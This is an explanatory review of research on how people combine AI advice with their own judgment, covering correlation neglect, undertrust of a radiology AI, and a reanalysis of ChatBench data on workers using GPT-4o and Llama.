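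In one round, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so participants saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could work out the original estimates from these numbers. If the average of 12 and another number is 10.5, the other number is 9. The best answer is the average of the four original estimates, which is 7.75. Someone who averages the four numbers on the screen gets 9.88, which is too high because computer A's 12 is part of all of them.

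The intermediaries passed the 9, the 10 and the 0 on to a control group unchanged. Both groups had the same information, so only the overlap could make their answers differ. The median answer was 8 in the control group and 9.2 in the group with overlapping reports.

Double counting happened to give the better answer in this round because the container held 10 items. But it gives computer A five-eighths of the total weight instead of a quarter, which makes the average squared error 75% larger over many rounds.

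The researchers scored each answer on a scale where 0 is the best estimate and 1 is full correlation neglect. Each participant's bias is the median score over ten rounds. Enke and Zimmermann report these results for the main versions of the task:

| Version of the task | Participants | Median bias |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reports (control) | 47 | 0.05 |
| Overlapping reports | 47 | 0.68 |
| Overlapping reports, triple the stakes | 47 | 0.65 |
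| Overlapping reports, hint to think about what the intermediaries do | 46 | 0.09 |
| Overlapping reports, advice to work out the computers' estimates | 47 | 0.00 |
| Overlapping reports, less complex task | 47 | 0.00 |
| Overlapping reports, traders in a market with feedback | 144 | 0.69 |

A bias of 0.68 corresponds very roughly to an awareness of 0.3 in the MIT model, whose scale runs the other way. Individual participants differed widely from the median, though. The researchers sorted the 94 participants who had overlapping reports and ordinary or triple stakes into two types. About 17% handled the overlap almost perfectly, while the other 83% had an average bias of 0.79.

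### Inattention, effort or lack of skill?

Tripling the stakes made no difference to double counting, which suggests that people weren't doing it to avoid the trouble of the correct calculation. The calculation wasn't too hard for most of them either, since the median bias disappeared when the instructions told people to work out the computers' estimates.

The hint about the intermediaries contained no new information and no advice on how to calculate, yet it removed most of the bias. Most participants had apparently not noticed the problem, although the diagram was in front of them. Some people continued to double count even with help. The mean bias, as opposed to the median, fell from 0.62 to about 0.25 with the hint and 0.33 with the advice.

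People seem to find overlap harder to notice than other distortions. When the intermediaries multiplied the estimates by 1.5, nearly everyone corrected for it. In another version, a machine added a known constant to reports that already overlapped. Participants subtracted the constant but still double counted the shared evidence.

The MIT model treats a person's awareness of overlap as a fixed trait. In these experiments, awareness depended heavily on how the researchers presented the task, so an estimate from one setting may not apply to another.

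It isn't clear which version of the task most resembles working with an AI. Someone with a single AI adviser has only two sources to combine, and people did well when the task was simpler. But the laboratory participants knew which reports contained computer A's estimate and could subtract it. A doctor usually doesn't know which features of an X-ray the AI relied on, so even a doctor who suspects an overlap can't correct for it.

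Feedback didn't help much either. In the market version, participants traded an asset whose value was the number they had to estimate, and they learned the true value after each of ten rounds. Their estimates before trading still had a median bias of 0.69. They could learn little from the feedback because the computers' estimates were so noisy. The right method typically missed by roughly a quarter of the true value and double counting by roughly a third, a difference that is hard to notice in ten rounds.

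Enke and Zimmermann's 2013 working paper also describes a more natural test. Participants read two overlapping newspaper articles about forecasts of German economic growth and then made their own forecast. They again neglected the overlap.

### Other experiments on correlation neglect

Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016), in *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice*, found a similar mistake in investment decisions. They gave 146 students in Berlin four pairs of problems. The two problems in a pair offered the same possible earnings, but the assets were independent in one and correlated in the other.

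In one pair, students first divided their money between two independent assets, E and F. They then divided it between G, which was identical to E, and H, which was half E and half F. Anyone who had split their money equally between E and F should have put everything into H. Only one student chose equivalent portfolios in all four pairs, and 60% never did.

In the statistical model that best fits these choices, 91% of the students ignored correlation completely. However, the data also support a simpler explanation, that students put half their money into each asset, whatever the assets were. Someone who averages their own opinion with an AI's might likewise seem to neglect the overlap in evidence without having any belief about it.

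Not every experiment finds the bias. In *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018), participants valued a lottery after watching its results and those of another lottery. The researchers told participants whether the lotteries' payoffs were independent, positively correlated or negatively correlated. The researchers found no sign of the kind of correlation neglect they were testing for, although Bayesian reasoning couldn't explain the valuations under negative correlation.

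*Belief formation under signal correlation* found that people give too much weight to strongly correlated signals and too little to weakly correlated ones, because they neglect correlation and also misjudge how noisy the signals are. A person in the MIT model who ignores overlap and undertrusts a weaker AI would behave in much the same way. If their trust is 0.6 and the AI is half as capable as they are, they would give the AI too little weight when the overlap is below about 57% and too much when it is above that. Apparent low trust may therefore come partly from misjudging noise.

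### The radiology experiment

None of these experiments involved an AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 professional radiologists on 324 past cases from Stanford University's hospitals. They published the first version in July 2023 and the latest in August 2026.

The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. For each patient, it gives the probability of several conditions, based only on the X-ray. Radiologists always saw the X-ray. The experiment varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. They then stated how likely each condition was and whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

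The researchers used three designs:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each of the four conditions.
- 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case.
- 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital to judge every case. A condition counted as present if these experts' average probability for it was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with these experts.

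The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a common measure of how well someone ranks patients with a condition above patients without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A statistical rule that combined the AI's probabilities with the radiologists' own would have scored 0.88, so using both could have improved on the AI alone.

The radiologists didn't achieve that gain. They moved their probabilities towards the AI's, closing 18.3% of the average distance, but on average they became no more accurate. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

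The average effect combines gains in some cases with losses in others. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and hurt when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

### How the researchers identified the two mistakes

Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's probability for a case with and without the AI, using the two designs in which radiologists read the same case both ways. They fitted this equation:

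$$\text{log-odds with AI} = b \times \text{AI's evidence} + d \times \text{own log-odds}$$

It has the same form as the weighted sum in the MIT model, where *b* is the weight on the AI's evidence and *d* is the weight on the radiologist's own evidence.

The strength of the AI's evidence can be measured on its own or by how much it adds to the radiologist's own reading. A radiologist who allows for overlap between the AI's evidence and their own reading should respond to what the AI adds, while one who neglects the overlap will respond to the AI's evidence taken alone. The researchers estimated what the AI added by training a statistical model to predict the experts' verdict from the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's.

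The two measures can even point in opposite directions. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds and has evidence of 8 to 1 for a condition, and an equally capable AI with 75% overlap reports 2 to 1 for it. The shared evidence is probably worth about 3.3 to 1, which is more than the AI's total. The rest of the AI's evidence therefore probably counts against the condition, and the radiologist should lower the odds from 8 to 1 to about 5 to 1. A radiologist who treats the AI's report as independent raises them to 16 to 1.

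The version in which radiologists responded to the AI's evidence taken alone fitted the data far better than the two versions in which they allowed for overlap. It put a weight of 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on the radiologists' own, which means a radiologist treats AI evidence of 9 to 1 as less than 2 to 1. The AI's weight was also well below the radiologists' own in the two versions that allowed for overlap, at 0.25 in one and 0.53 in the other, so the finding that radiologists trust the AI too little doesn't depend on the finding that they ignore the overlap.

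Undertrust alone can't explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists worse. A radiologist who correctly identified the AI's new information but gave it too little weight would still improve, moving part of the way from 8 to 1 towards 5 to 1. To get worse, they would have to move in the wrong direction or too far.

The researchers tested this by sorting cases by how the AI's evidence alone compared with what it added. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the AI's predictions changed the average error in the stated probability. Negative numbers are improvements.

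| AI's evidence taken alone | Share of cases | Actual change | Predicted with undertrust only | Predicted with both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too strong | 25.1% | −9.5 | −14.3 | −1.8 |
| Right direction, too strong | 52.4% | +3.2 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −6.0 | +2.3 |

Radiologists did worse with the AI in the cases where neglect predicts harm, and only the version with both mistakes correctly predicts the direction of all three effects. It predicts their sizes much less well. In the first row, it predicts less than a fifth of the actual improvement, and the version with only undertrust comes closer.

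This is good evidence that radiologists misjudged overlap, but the researchers hadn't registered this part of the analysis in advance. The analysis also assumes that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything the radiologist and the AI both saw in the X-ray. If they don't, the estimate of what the AI added is wrong.

### Could the radiologists have had other reasons?

When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, radiologists on average lowered their own estimates of its probability. Fear of being sued for a missed diagnosis doesn't easily explain this, since it might lead a radiologist to raise an estimate when the AI's is higher, but never to lower one. Agarwal and colleagues tested that explanation and found that their own explanation fitted the data better.

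The radiologists didn't seem to be using the AI to save effort either. Readings took about 4% longer with the AI. The researchers offered some radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accurate probabilities, and this made no significant difference to the results.

Inattention is harder to rule out as a cause of the low weight on the AI. A radiologist who took the AI's evidence at face value in one case out of four, and ignored it in the others, would give it an average weight of 0.25. The MIT model would represent this radiologist as giving the evidence a weight of 0.25 in every case.

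A bad opinion of the AI doesn't explain why radiologists gave it little weight. Before the experiment, they saw figures on the AI's performance and 50 example cases. Only 16% of those who answered the final survey thought it was inaccurate. This fits how Kong and colleagues define trust, as a discount people apply to the AI's reports rather than a belief about its ability.

Most of the radiologists were less accurate than the AI, but as a group they gave its evidence about 30% of the weight they gave their own. Overlap between the two sets of evidence doesn't justify this low weight either. In the MIT model, a person who is less capable than the AI should give its evidence more weight than their own, however much the two overlap.

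The model's assumptions about how the radiologists behave are more accurate than its predictions of their results. With an even prior and a trust of 0.3, the model predicts that advice can hurt only if the overlap is above 85% and the AI is weaker than the person. At least 78% of the radiologists should therefore have improved, but only 48% did. One reason may be that the prior was not even, because the medical conditions were fairly uncommon (the radiologists' average stated probability was 23%). Another may be that the experiment scored probabilities, which double counting can distort without changing the yes-or-no answer.

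### Who accepts wrong advice?

Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a study in which people seem to trust an AI too much. Orson Xu of Columbia University, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. They asked primary care clinicians and people without medical training to diagnose skin diseases from medical images, with and without an AI. The AI's prediction came alone or with an explanation, such as a heat map of the important parts of the image or text written by a language model.

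The AI generally made both groups more accurate. The non-experts improved mainly by deferring to it, and they trusted the language model's explanations whether right or wrong. Incorrect advice didn't mislead the clinicians, who did best when they saw only the prediction.

Accepting wrong advice isn't proof of overtrust, however. Suppose two people both weigh an AI's evidence perfectly. The AI is right 80.7% of the time, and its evidence doesn't overlap with theirs. Working alone, one person is as accurate as the AI and the other is right only 56.3% of the time. Under the MIT model, when the AI is wrong, the more accurate person gives the same wrong answer in 38% of cases and the less accurate one in 89%. The less accurate person has little evidence with which to overrule the AI, and following it is still their best policy because it is usually right.

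The non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. This is a better sign of misplaced trust, because a vague explanation contains less evidence than a specific one and so should have less influence.

### What decides whether people trust too little or too much?

Expertise affects both how much weight people should give an adviser's evidence and how much they actually give it. The radiologists had strong opinions of their own and gave the AI too little weight, while the non-experts in the skin study had little knowledge of their own to weigh against it. But more expertise doesn't reliably help people use AI better. Agarwal and colleagues cite a reanalysis of their data in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy predicted which radiologists gained from the AI. They also cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view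 of their own accuracy gained the most.

How far people follow a chatbot also depends on the task. In Bean and colleagues' medical experiment, people often ignored relevant conditions that the chatbot had mentioned, but most of Jones and colleagues' students followed a chatbot even after it had repeatedly been wrong. This may be partly because the students' chatbot argued for a single answer to a set question, while people in the medical experiment had to pick the relevant information out of a conversation.

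The way an AI expresses uncertainty can also mislead people. When CheXpert gave a condition a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own probability. According to Agarwal and colleagues, combining the evidence correctly would have lowered it. A radiologist may read "30%" as a warning that the condition could be present, even though the AI detected little evidence of it in the same X-ray. People may therefore give a stated probability the wrong weight, and the skin study suggests that explanations in words can make this problem worse for non-experts.

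Feedback seems to correct misplaced trust more easily than double counting. After feedback, the students in Jones and colleagues' study were less willing to follow a bad chatbot, but the traders in Enke and Zimmermann's study kept double counting. People who learn that an adviser was wrong have a reason to rely on it less, but they don't learn whether its evidence was new.

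## What did the model find in data from real workers?

Kong and colleagues applied the model to 2,199 pairs of answers, each from a worker who answered a test question alone and then again after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with the AI's help. The researchers estimate that workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and workers using the stronger of two chatbots did worse than that chatbot alone. The data contain no case of the harm that the model predicts from double counting, and they can't be used to tell whether workers noticed the overlap.

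### Where the answers came from

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, tested whether an AI's score on a standard exam predicts how well people do with its help. They took 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of language models. The questions each have four options and cover mathematics (elementary, high school and college), conceptual physics and moral reasoning.

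The participants were US workers on Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies. (Kong and colleagues describe them as workers on MTurk, a different site.) Each worker answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, and earned $5 plus 10 cents per right answer. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned each worker to GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta, without saying which. Workers could write whatever they liked to the chatbot, but they couldn't paste in the question.

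Some workers went straight to the chatbot, while others first answered each question alone. Kong and colleagues used only the second group, because the model requires answers from the same person with and without the chatbot. Before answering, workers said whether they were "not", "somewhat" or "very" confident that they knew how to approach the question.

This gave 2,894 pairs. Kong and colleagues identified the right answer to each question from workers who had got it right alone, so they dropped 10 pairs whose questions no worker had got right alone. They also set aside 685 pairs, almost a quarter, in which the chatbot never committed to one option. The remaining 2,199 pairs come from 315 workers and 389 questions, with 1,160 pairs for GPT-4o and 1,039 for Llama.

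### Both chatbots helped

The average gain was 21.3 percentage points (95% interval 19.1 to 23.5). The results for each chatbot were:

| Chatbot | Person alone | Team | AI alone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 85.1% | 88.4% | Automation |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 62.5% | 79.5% | 78.7% | Tie between team and AI |

(The figures for the person alone follow from the other published results.)

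With GPT-4o, the AI was right and the worker's final answer was wrong in 89 cases, and the reverse was true in 51. If the AI's answers and the workers' final answers were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in a thousand times (p = 0.002). With Llama, the split was 66 to 74, which could easily be chance (p = 0.55). Kong and colleagues therefore place GPT-4o in the automation region and Llama on the boundary between complementarity and automation.

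Workers with GPT-4o gained 8.1 points more than workers with Llama. To find out why, Kong and colleagues sorted the pairs into four groups by whether the worker alone was right and whether the AI was right. They calculated how often workers in each group reached the right answer, pooling the two chatbots, and then applied these rates to each chatbot's mix of the four groups. The difference in mix accounts for about 93% of the 8.1-point gap (95% interval: 68% to 148%). The interval extends above 100% because the size of the gap is also uncertain.

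Kong and colleagues attribute this 93% to the AI's capability. But the mix of cases also depends on the workers, and those who used GPT-4o were about 2.5 points less accurate on their own, which left them more room to improve. A separate test found no sign that workers reacted differently to the two chatbots in cases of the same kind (p = 0.92). This supports the model's assumption that people treat different AIs alike, at least when nobody tells them which AI they are using.

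### What counts as the AI alone?

Kong and colleagues counted the option the chatbot recommended during its conversation with the worker as the "AI alone" answer, so the worker's messages could have made that answer more or less accurate. Chang and colleagues tested the AI without a person by giving each chatbot the full text of every question 50 times.

Averaged over all 396 questions, their results are quite different, especially for Llama:

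| Chatbot | Person alone | Team | AI alone, given the full question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 78% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 61% | 73% | 64% |

The team figures here are for workers who answered alone first, and they include conversations in which the chatbot never gave a definite answer. By this measure, workers with Llama were clearly more accurate than either the workers or Llama alone, which is complementarity rather than a tie. Workers with GPT-4o were nine points less accurate than GPT-4o alone, instead of three.

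Conversations could make an AI's answers better or worse. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the worker's final answer was wrong, even though GPT-4o always got the question right on its own. GPT-4o gave the worker the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. The worker had often asked a related but different question or left out essential information, much as people did in Bean and colleagues' medical experiment.

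Chang and colleagues also looked at questions that the chatbots almost always got wrong on their own but that workers got right with a chatbot's help. In nearly half of these conversations, the chatbot gave the right answer, so the workers' messages seem to have helped it do so.

Chang and colleagues' measure is the better guide to automation, because an employer who replaced workers with an AI would give it the full question. Kong and colleagues' measure is better for studying how people use advice once they have it, which is what the model describes. But that measure leaves out losses from conversations that fail to produce an answer.

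### Turning answers into evidence

The model needs a log-likelihood ratio for the worker and another for the AI. ChatBench contains neither, so Kong and colleagues built substitutes from how often the worker and the AI were each right.

They scored workers by stated confidence. Workers were right 28.7% of the time when they were "not confident", 56.9% when "somewhat confident" and 78.7% when "very confident". Converted to log-odds, these percentages give scores of −0.91, +0.28 and +1.31. Every worker with the same stated confidence gets the same score, whether or not the answer was right.

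Kong and colleagues scored the AI on its answers to the same question over 50 repeated runs. If the AI was right in 40 of them, its score is the natural logarithm of 40/10, or +1.39. A perfect record would give an infinite score, so they kept the percentage of correct answers between 0.5% and 99.5%, which limits the scores to between −5.29 and +5.29. In about 62% of the pairs, the AI got the question right every time or wrong every time, so its score is at one of these limits.

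The researchers estimated capability from the gap between the average scores for right and wrong answers. The estimates were about 0.39 for the workers, 2.02 for GPT-4o and 1.64 for Llama, so both chatbots had at least four times the workers' capability.

Finally, they used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict from the two scores whether a worker's final answer was right. The coefficients are the model's weights on the worker's own evidence and the AI's.

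### Why one AI isn't enough

If a person gives an AI little weight, the reason could be low trust or a correct allowance for overlap. Data on a single AI can't separate the two.

Suppose a person with a capability of 1 gives a weight of 0.39 to an AI with a capability of 0.8 and 25% overlap. That person could be ignoring overlap and have a trust of 0.39, or be fully aware of overlap and have a trust of 0.5. With an equally capable AI that has 75% overlap, the person who ignores overlap would still give a weight of 0.39, while the fully aware person would lower it to 0.23.

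Trust generally multiplies the weight on both AIs equally, so dividing one weight by the other cancels it out. A person who ignores overlap gives both AIs the same weight, so the ratio is 1. Someone who allows for overlap usually has a different ratio, and its size indicates how much of the overlap they notice. Once this awareness is known, either weight is enough to calculate the person's trust.

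The method requires two AIs with clearly different overlaps and people whose awareness and trust are the same with both. In ChatBench each worker used only one chatbot, so Kong and colleagues have to compare two groups of workers. Random assignment makes large differences between the groups unlikely but doesn't rule them out.

### How far did workers trust the AI?

Kong and colleagues estimate the workers' trust at 0.285 (95% interval 0.246 to 0.322). A second method, which measures the workers' evidence differently, gives 0.254. Both are close to the weight of 0.26 that Agarwal and colleagues found for radiologists.

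The trust estimate depends partly on the cap. If the limits are 2% and 98%, a perfect record counts as odds of 49 to 1, and if they are 0.1% and 99.9%, it counts as 999 to 1. Across the limits that Kong and colleagues tried, trust ranged from 0.22 to 0.37, far below 1.

A more basic problem is that the AI in the model reports exactly how strong its evidence is, but workers in ChatBench never saw the AI's score. A worker read a few messages and had no way of knowing that the chatbot had answered the same question correctly 50 times out of 50. Without that information, even a perfectly rational worker could appear to have low trust.

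The chatbot's answer in the conversation could also differ from its usual one. According to Chang and colleagues, if workers' final answers had been as accurate on each question as the AI alone, the correlation between the two accuracies would have been at least 0.90, but it was 0.46. The AI's score is therefore a rough guide to what the worker read, and such errors tend to lower the estimated weight.

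In the model, only the ratio of the two weights affects which answer a person gives, while noisy data can shrink both weights. Kong and colleagues don't report the weights, but their estimates imply about 0.27 for either chatbot's evidence. For the workers' own evidence, they imply about 0.25 with GPT-4o and 0.55 with Llama. Workers thus gave GPT-4o's evidence about as much weight as their own, and Llama's about half as much. Under the second method's overlap estimates, the ideal would have been about one and a half times as much for GPT-4o and nearly twice as much for Llama. Workers with GPT-4o therefore undertrusted it much less than the figure of 0.285 suggests.

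Workers also did not often reject good advice. When the chatbot recommended the right option, their final answers were right 91% of the time with GPT-4o and 92% with Llama. When it recommended a wrong option, they were still right 38% of the time with GPT-4o and 33% with Llama.

There is more direct evidence that workers trusted GPT-4o too little. When they disagreed with it, they followed it about 70% of the time, but a simulated rule that followed it 92% of the time was more accurate. The data don't establish how much they undertrusted it. Other groups may trust an AI more, as the non-experts in the skin disease study that Zewe describes seem to have done.

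### How much did the evidence overlap?

Kong and colleagues estimated overlap directly as the slope of the person's score against the AI's score among cases with the same outcome. Workers stated their confidence on only three levels, so for this calculation the researchers gave each question a human score based on the share of workers who got it right alone.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
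| Mathematics | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Physics | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All subjects | 0.071 | 0.127 | 0.08 |

If the estimates are taken at face value, about 93% of GPT-4o's evidence and 87% of Llama's was new to the workers. The difference between the chatbots is statistically significant (0.056, 95% interval 0.015 to 0.097). Kong and colleagues suggest that smaller models rely more on cues that people also use, while larger ones provide more new evidence. They explain the differences between subjects similarly, suggesting that people and AIs follow the same procedures in mathematics but differ more in their approaches to moral reasoning.

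Question difficulty may be a simpler explanation for the differences between subjects. The mathematics questions come from three levels of schooling, and both people and AIs do worse at each higher level. Unaided workers were right on roughly 80% of elementary questions, 43% of high school questions and a third of college questions. Llama's accuracy fell from 88% to 64% to 41%, and GPT-4o's fell too. This shared decline alone would produce a positive slope in mathematics, even if the workers and the AI used completely different evidence. The physics and moral questions each come from a single set, so the effect is likely to be weaker there.

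The slope shows whether people and AIs find the same questions hard, but double counting depends on whether a particular worker and the AI rely on the same evidence in a particular case. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their human score describes the group of workers rather than an individual, and they don't present the overlaps as precise estimates.

The slope also depends on the scale of the AI's scores. Halving every score would double the slope, although Kong and colleagues write that rescaling the scores wouldn't affect the estimate. The estimated overlap therefore depends on the cap, just as trust does. The cap could also distort the comparison between the chatbots, because GPT-4o's scores reach it more often than Llama's.

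Conversation can create overlap that the estimate misses. If a worker misreads a question and passes the mistake on to the chatbot, both will make the same error. The AI's scores can't reflect this because they come from runs in which it had the full question and no contact with the worker. Chang and colleagues found that only 34% of conversations went as a standard test would, with the worker asking nearly the original question and submitting the chatbot's answer.

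### Did workers notice the overlap?

Kong and colleagues' two methods give very different estimates of awareness. One gives 0.315, which means that workers allowed for about a third of the overlap. The other gives 1, the highest possible value. The researchers conclude that they can't determine awareness precisely from the data, but they say the data rule out a value of 0.

The figure of 0.315 comes from a method that infers overlap instead of measuring it. For each chatbot, the method takes one weight for the workers' own evidence and one for the AI's. It then finds the awareness, trust and two overlaps that best reproduce these four weights. The resulting overlaps are 0.478 for GPT-4o and 0.365 for Llama. These are several times larger than the direct estimates, and they rank the two chatbots in the opposite order.

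These overlaps are also impossible under the model, because λτ_A would exceed τ_H. For GPT-4o, the shared evidence would amount to 0.478 × 2.02 = 0.97, but the workers' total is about 0.39. With these capabilities, the overlap can be at most 0.19 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for Llama. Kong and colleagues searched overlaps up to 0.99 without enforcing this limit. The awareness value of 0.315 goes with these impossible overlaps, which is a good reason to disregard it.

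The other method uses the direct estimates of overlap, which stay within the limit. But these overlaps are so small and similar that being aware of them makes almost no difference to the weights. With the capabilities above, a fully aware person would give GPT-4o's evidence only about 2% more weight than Llama's, and a person who ignored overlap would weigh them equally. The sample is too small to detect such a difference reliably.

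Kong and colleagues give three reasons for ruling out an awareness of 0:

- Forcing awareness to be 0 makes the first method's fit 141 times worse. Nearly all of this comes from the workers' own evidence, which should then have a weight of exactly 1 but has implied weights of about 0.25 and 0.55. Noise in the three-level confidence scale could cause such low weights even if workers ignored overlap completely.
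- The strength of the AI's evidence helps to predict workers' final answers, even after taking into account whether the worker alone and the AI were right. This result is only just significant (p = 0.048). It could also arise because chatbots explain themselves better on questions they find easy.
- The direct estimates of overlap are above zero in every resampling of the data. This is evidence that overlap exists, but not that workers noticed it.

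None of these is strong evidence that workers allowed for overlap, so they may have ignored it completely. With the direct estimates of overlap and a trust of 1, the model predicts that doing so would lower accuracy only slightly, by at most about 0.3 points with either chatbot.

### Do the data confirm the model's predictions?

Kong and colleagues assigned each chatbot to a region by comparing the accuracies they observed, rather than using the model's thresholds to predict the region. They explain that the accuracy formula doesn't fit these data well, partly because the questions have four options while the model has two answers. Someone who guesses is right 25% of the time rather than 50%, and when a worker and an AI disagree, both can be wrong. The formula also assumes an even prior, which doesn't fit the 61.2% accuracy of workers alone.

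Putting the estimates into the formulas anyway gives a rough test. With a trust of 0.285 and the direct estimates of overlap, the predictions are:

| Chatbot | Predicted team, awareness 0 | Predicted team, awareness 1 | Predicted AI alone | Observed team | Observed AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 82.6% | 84.3% | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 77.6% | 80.5% | 81.7% | 79.5% | 78.7% |

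The model correctly predicts automation for GPT-4o. It also predicts automation for Llama, but in that case the team and the AI tied. Workers could read the chatbot's reasoning and sometimes spot a mistake, which the model's fixed weights don't allow for. Chang and colleagues found that workers corrected Llama's mistakes much more often than GPT-4o's.

Kong and colleagues say the data validate the model's central claim that the AI's capability determines how much people gain, while people's behaviour stays about the same. The data fit this claim, but they would also fit most other theories, since a better adviser should usually help more. ChatBench doesn't test the model's distinctive prediction that an informative AI can make people less accurate.

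According to the model, a person with a trust of 0.285 who ignores overlap can lose accuracy only if the overlap is above 0.86 and the AI is less capable than the person. The highest direct estimate of overlap is 0.25, for Llama in mathematics, and both chatbots were far more capable than the workers. The chatbots mostly told the workers things they didn't know, and accuracy rose by 21 points. These are the only data on real decisions in the paper. Zewe opens MIT's announcement by warning about a different case, in which even the most capable AI won't improve people's accuracy if they don't realise it is telling them what they already know.

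One result in Chang and colleagues' tables does resemble impairment. Workers in the Llama group answered 79% of moral questions correctly alone and 74% with Llama's help, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.32). Even if it is real, double counting probably didn't cause it, because moral reasoning is the subject in which Kong and colleagues found no overlap.

### What would change with stronger AIs?

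Both chatbots date from 2024. Today's leading AIs would answer nearly all of these questions correctly, so the people in ChatBench could rarely improve on their answers.

If an AI always recommended the right option and workers reacted to it as they did to GPT-4o and Llama, the team would be right at most about 92% of the time, since workers given the right answer still got about 8% of questions wrong. The AI's lead over the team would grow from three points to at least eight. Amin and colleagues argued in February that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. Workers who used a nearly perfect AI for long enough would probably learn to follow it, but ChatBench can't show how quickly, because each worker used a chatbot for only nine questions.

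On questions like these, a more accurate AI would make undertrust more harmful and double counting even less important than it was in these data. An AI that is right 99% of the time has a capability of about 10.8, so workers with a capability of 0.39 would already have less than 4% of its evidence, which is all they could count twice.

Researchers can observe the predicted harm only in tasks where people are more accurate than the AI and already have most of its evidence. Kong and colleagues suggest applying their method to radiologists, using data like those of Agarwal and colleagues. Those radiologists and the AI examined the same X-rays, so their evidence probably overlapped more than in ChatBench, but most of the radiologists were less accurate than the AI.

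## How could a team be made more accurate?

Kong and colleagues draw three remedies from their model: choosing who makes the decision, changing how much people trust the AI, and training the AI on what people miss. They didn't test any of them on people. Other researchers' experiments give the most support to the first remedy, but in those experiments the choice between the person and the AI is made separately for each case.

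### Withhold, show or automate

In the model, a team could become more accurate by withholding the AI's advice when the AI's capability is below the augmentation threshold, showing the advice when it is between the two thresholds, and letting the AI decide alone when it is above the automation threshold.

Withholding the AI's advice helps little when both answers are equally common, since a person who doesn't overtrust the AI loses at most 1.4 percentage points of accuracy by seeing it. Such small losses are hard to detect. In the worked case at 90% overlap, an AI with a capability of 0.4 lowered the person's accuracy from 76.0% to 75.2%. According to the model, the advice would change that person's answer in about 9% of cases, and only slightly more of those changes would be for the worse than for the better. An organisation would need about 5,000 cases, each answered with and without the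 advice, before the difference exceeded two standard errors.

Automating the task can raise accuracy more. In ChatBench, GPT-4o alone scored three points higher than workers who had its help when it answered in conversation, and nine points higher when it received the full question.

To use the rule, an organisation has to estimate the person's and the AI's capabilities, the overlap between them, and the person's trust in the AI. Kong and colleagues explain that these estimates require people's answers with and without the AI, the AI's own answers, and the right answers. But anyone who has those data can compare the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI, and pick the highest. The formulas are more useful for predicting what would happen with a different AI, before anyone has worked with it.

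### Choosing case by case

Kong and colleagues' rule makes one choice for a whole job, although the AI's confidence may be 99% on one answer and 55% on the next. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested a finer rule. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false, and could search the web. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

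In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. The researchers measured how often people were right at each level of that probability. When the probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they clearly improved on the AI. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy the AI.

The second stage tested five arrangements on about 2,000 new people. The last row gives the AI's accuracy alone, for comparison:

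| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | No AI probability | 68.9% |
| People | AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People | One of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | No AI probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | AI's probability | 74.9% |
| AI | (Nobody decides with it) | 73.3% |

On average, the AI alone was more accurate than people with its advice, and both were more accurate than people alone. The MIT rule therefore favors full automation, which was 73.3% accurate. Giving people the uncertain statements raised accuracy by a further 1.6 points, which was statistically significant.

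The MIT model can produce the same pattern when applied to single cases. For example, a person might be right 76.0% of the time alone, have a trust of 0.5, and get only new evidence from the AI. When the AI is 70% sure, this person is right 78.8% of the time with its advice, so the person should decide. When the AI is 90% sure, the person is right only 88.5% of the time with its advice, so the AI should decide.

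The AI's advice mattered much less once the AI handled the cases it was confident about. Showing people its probability for the remaining statements added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, compared with 3.5 points when people had to decide everything. The radiology experiment's 2023 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), similarly recommends giving cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance, unless someone can correct the radiologists' mistakes in using it.

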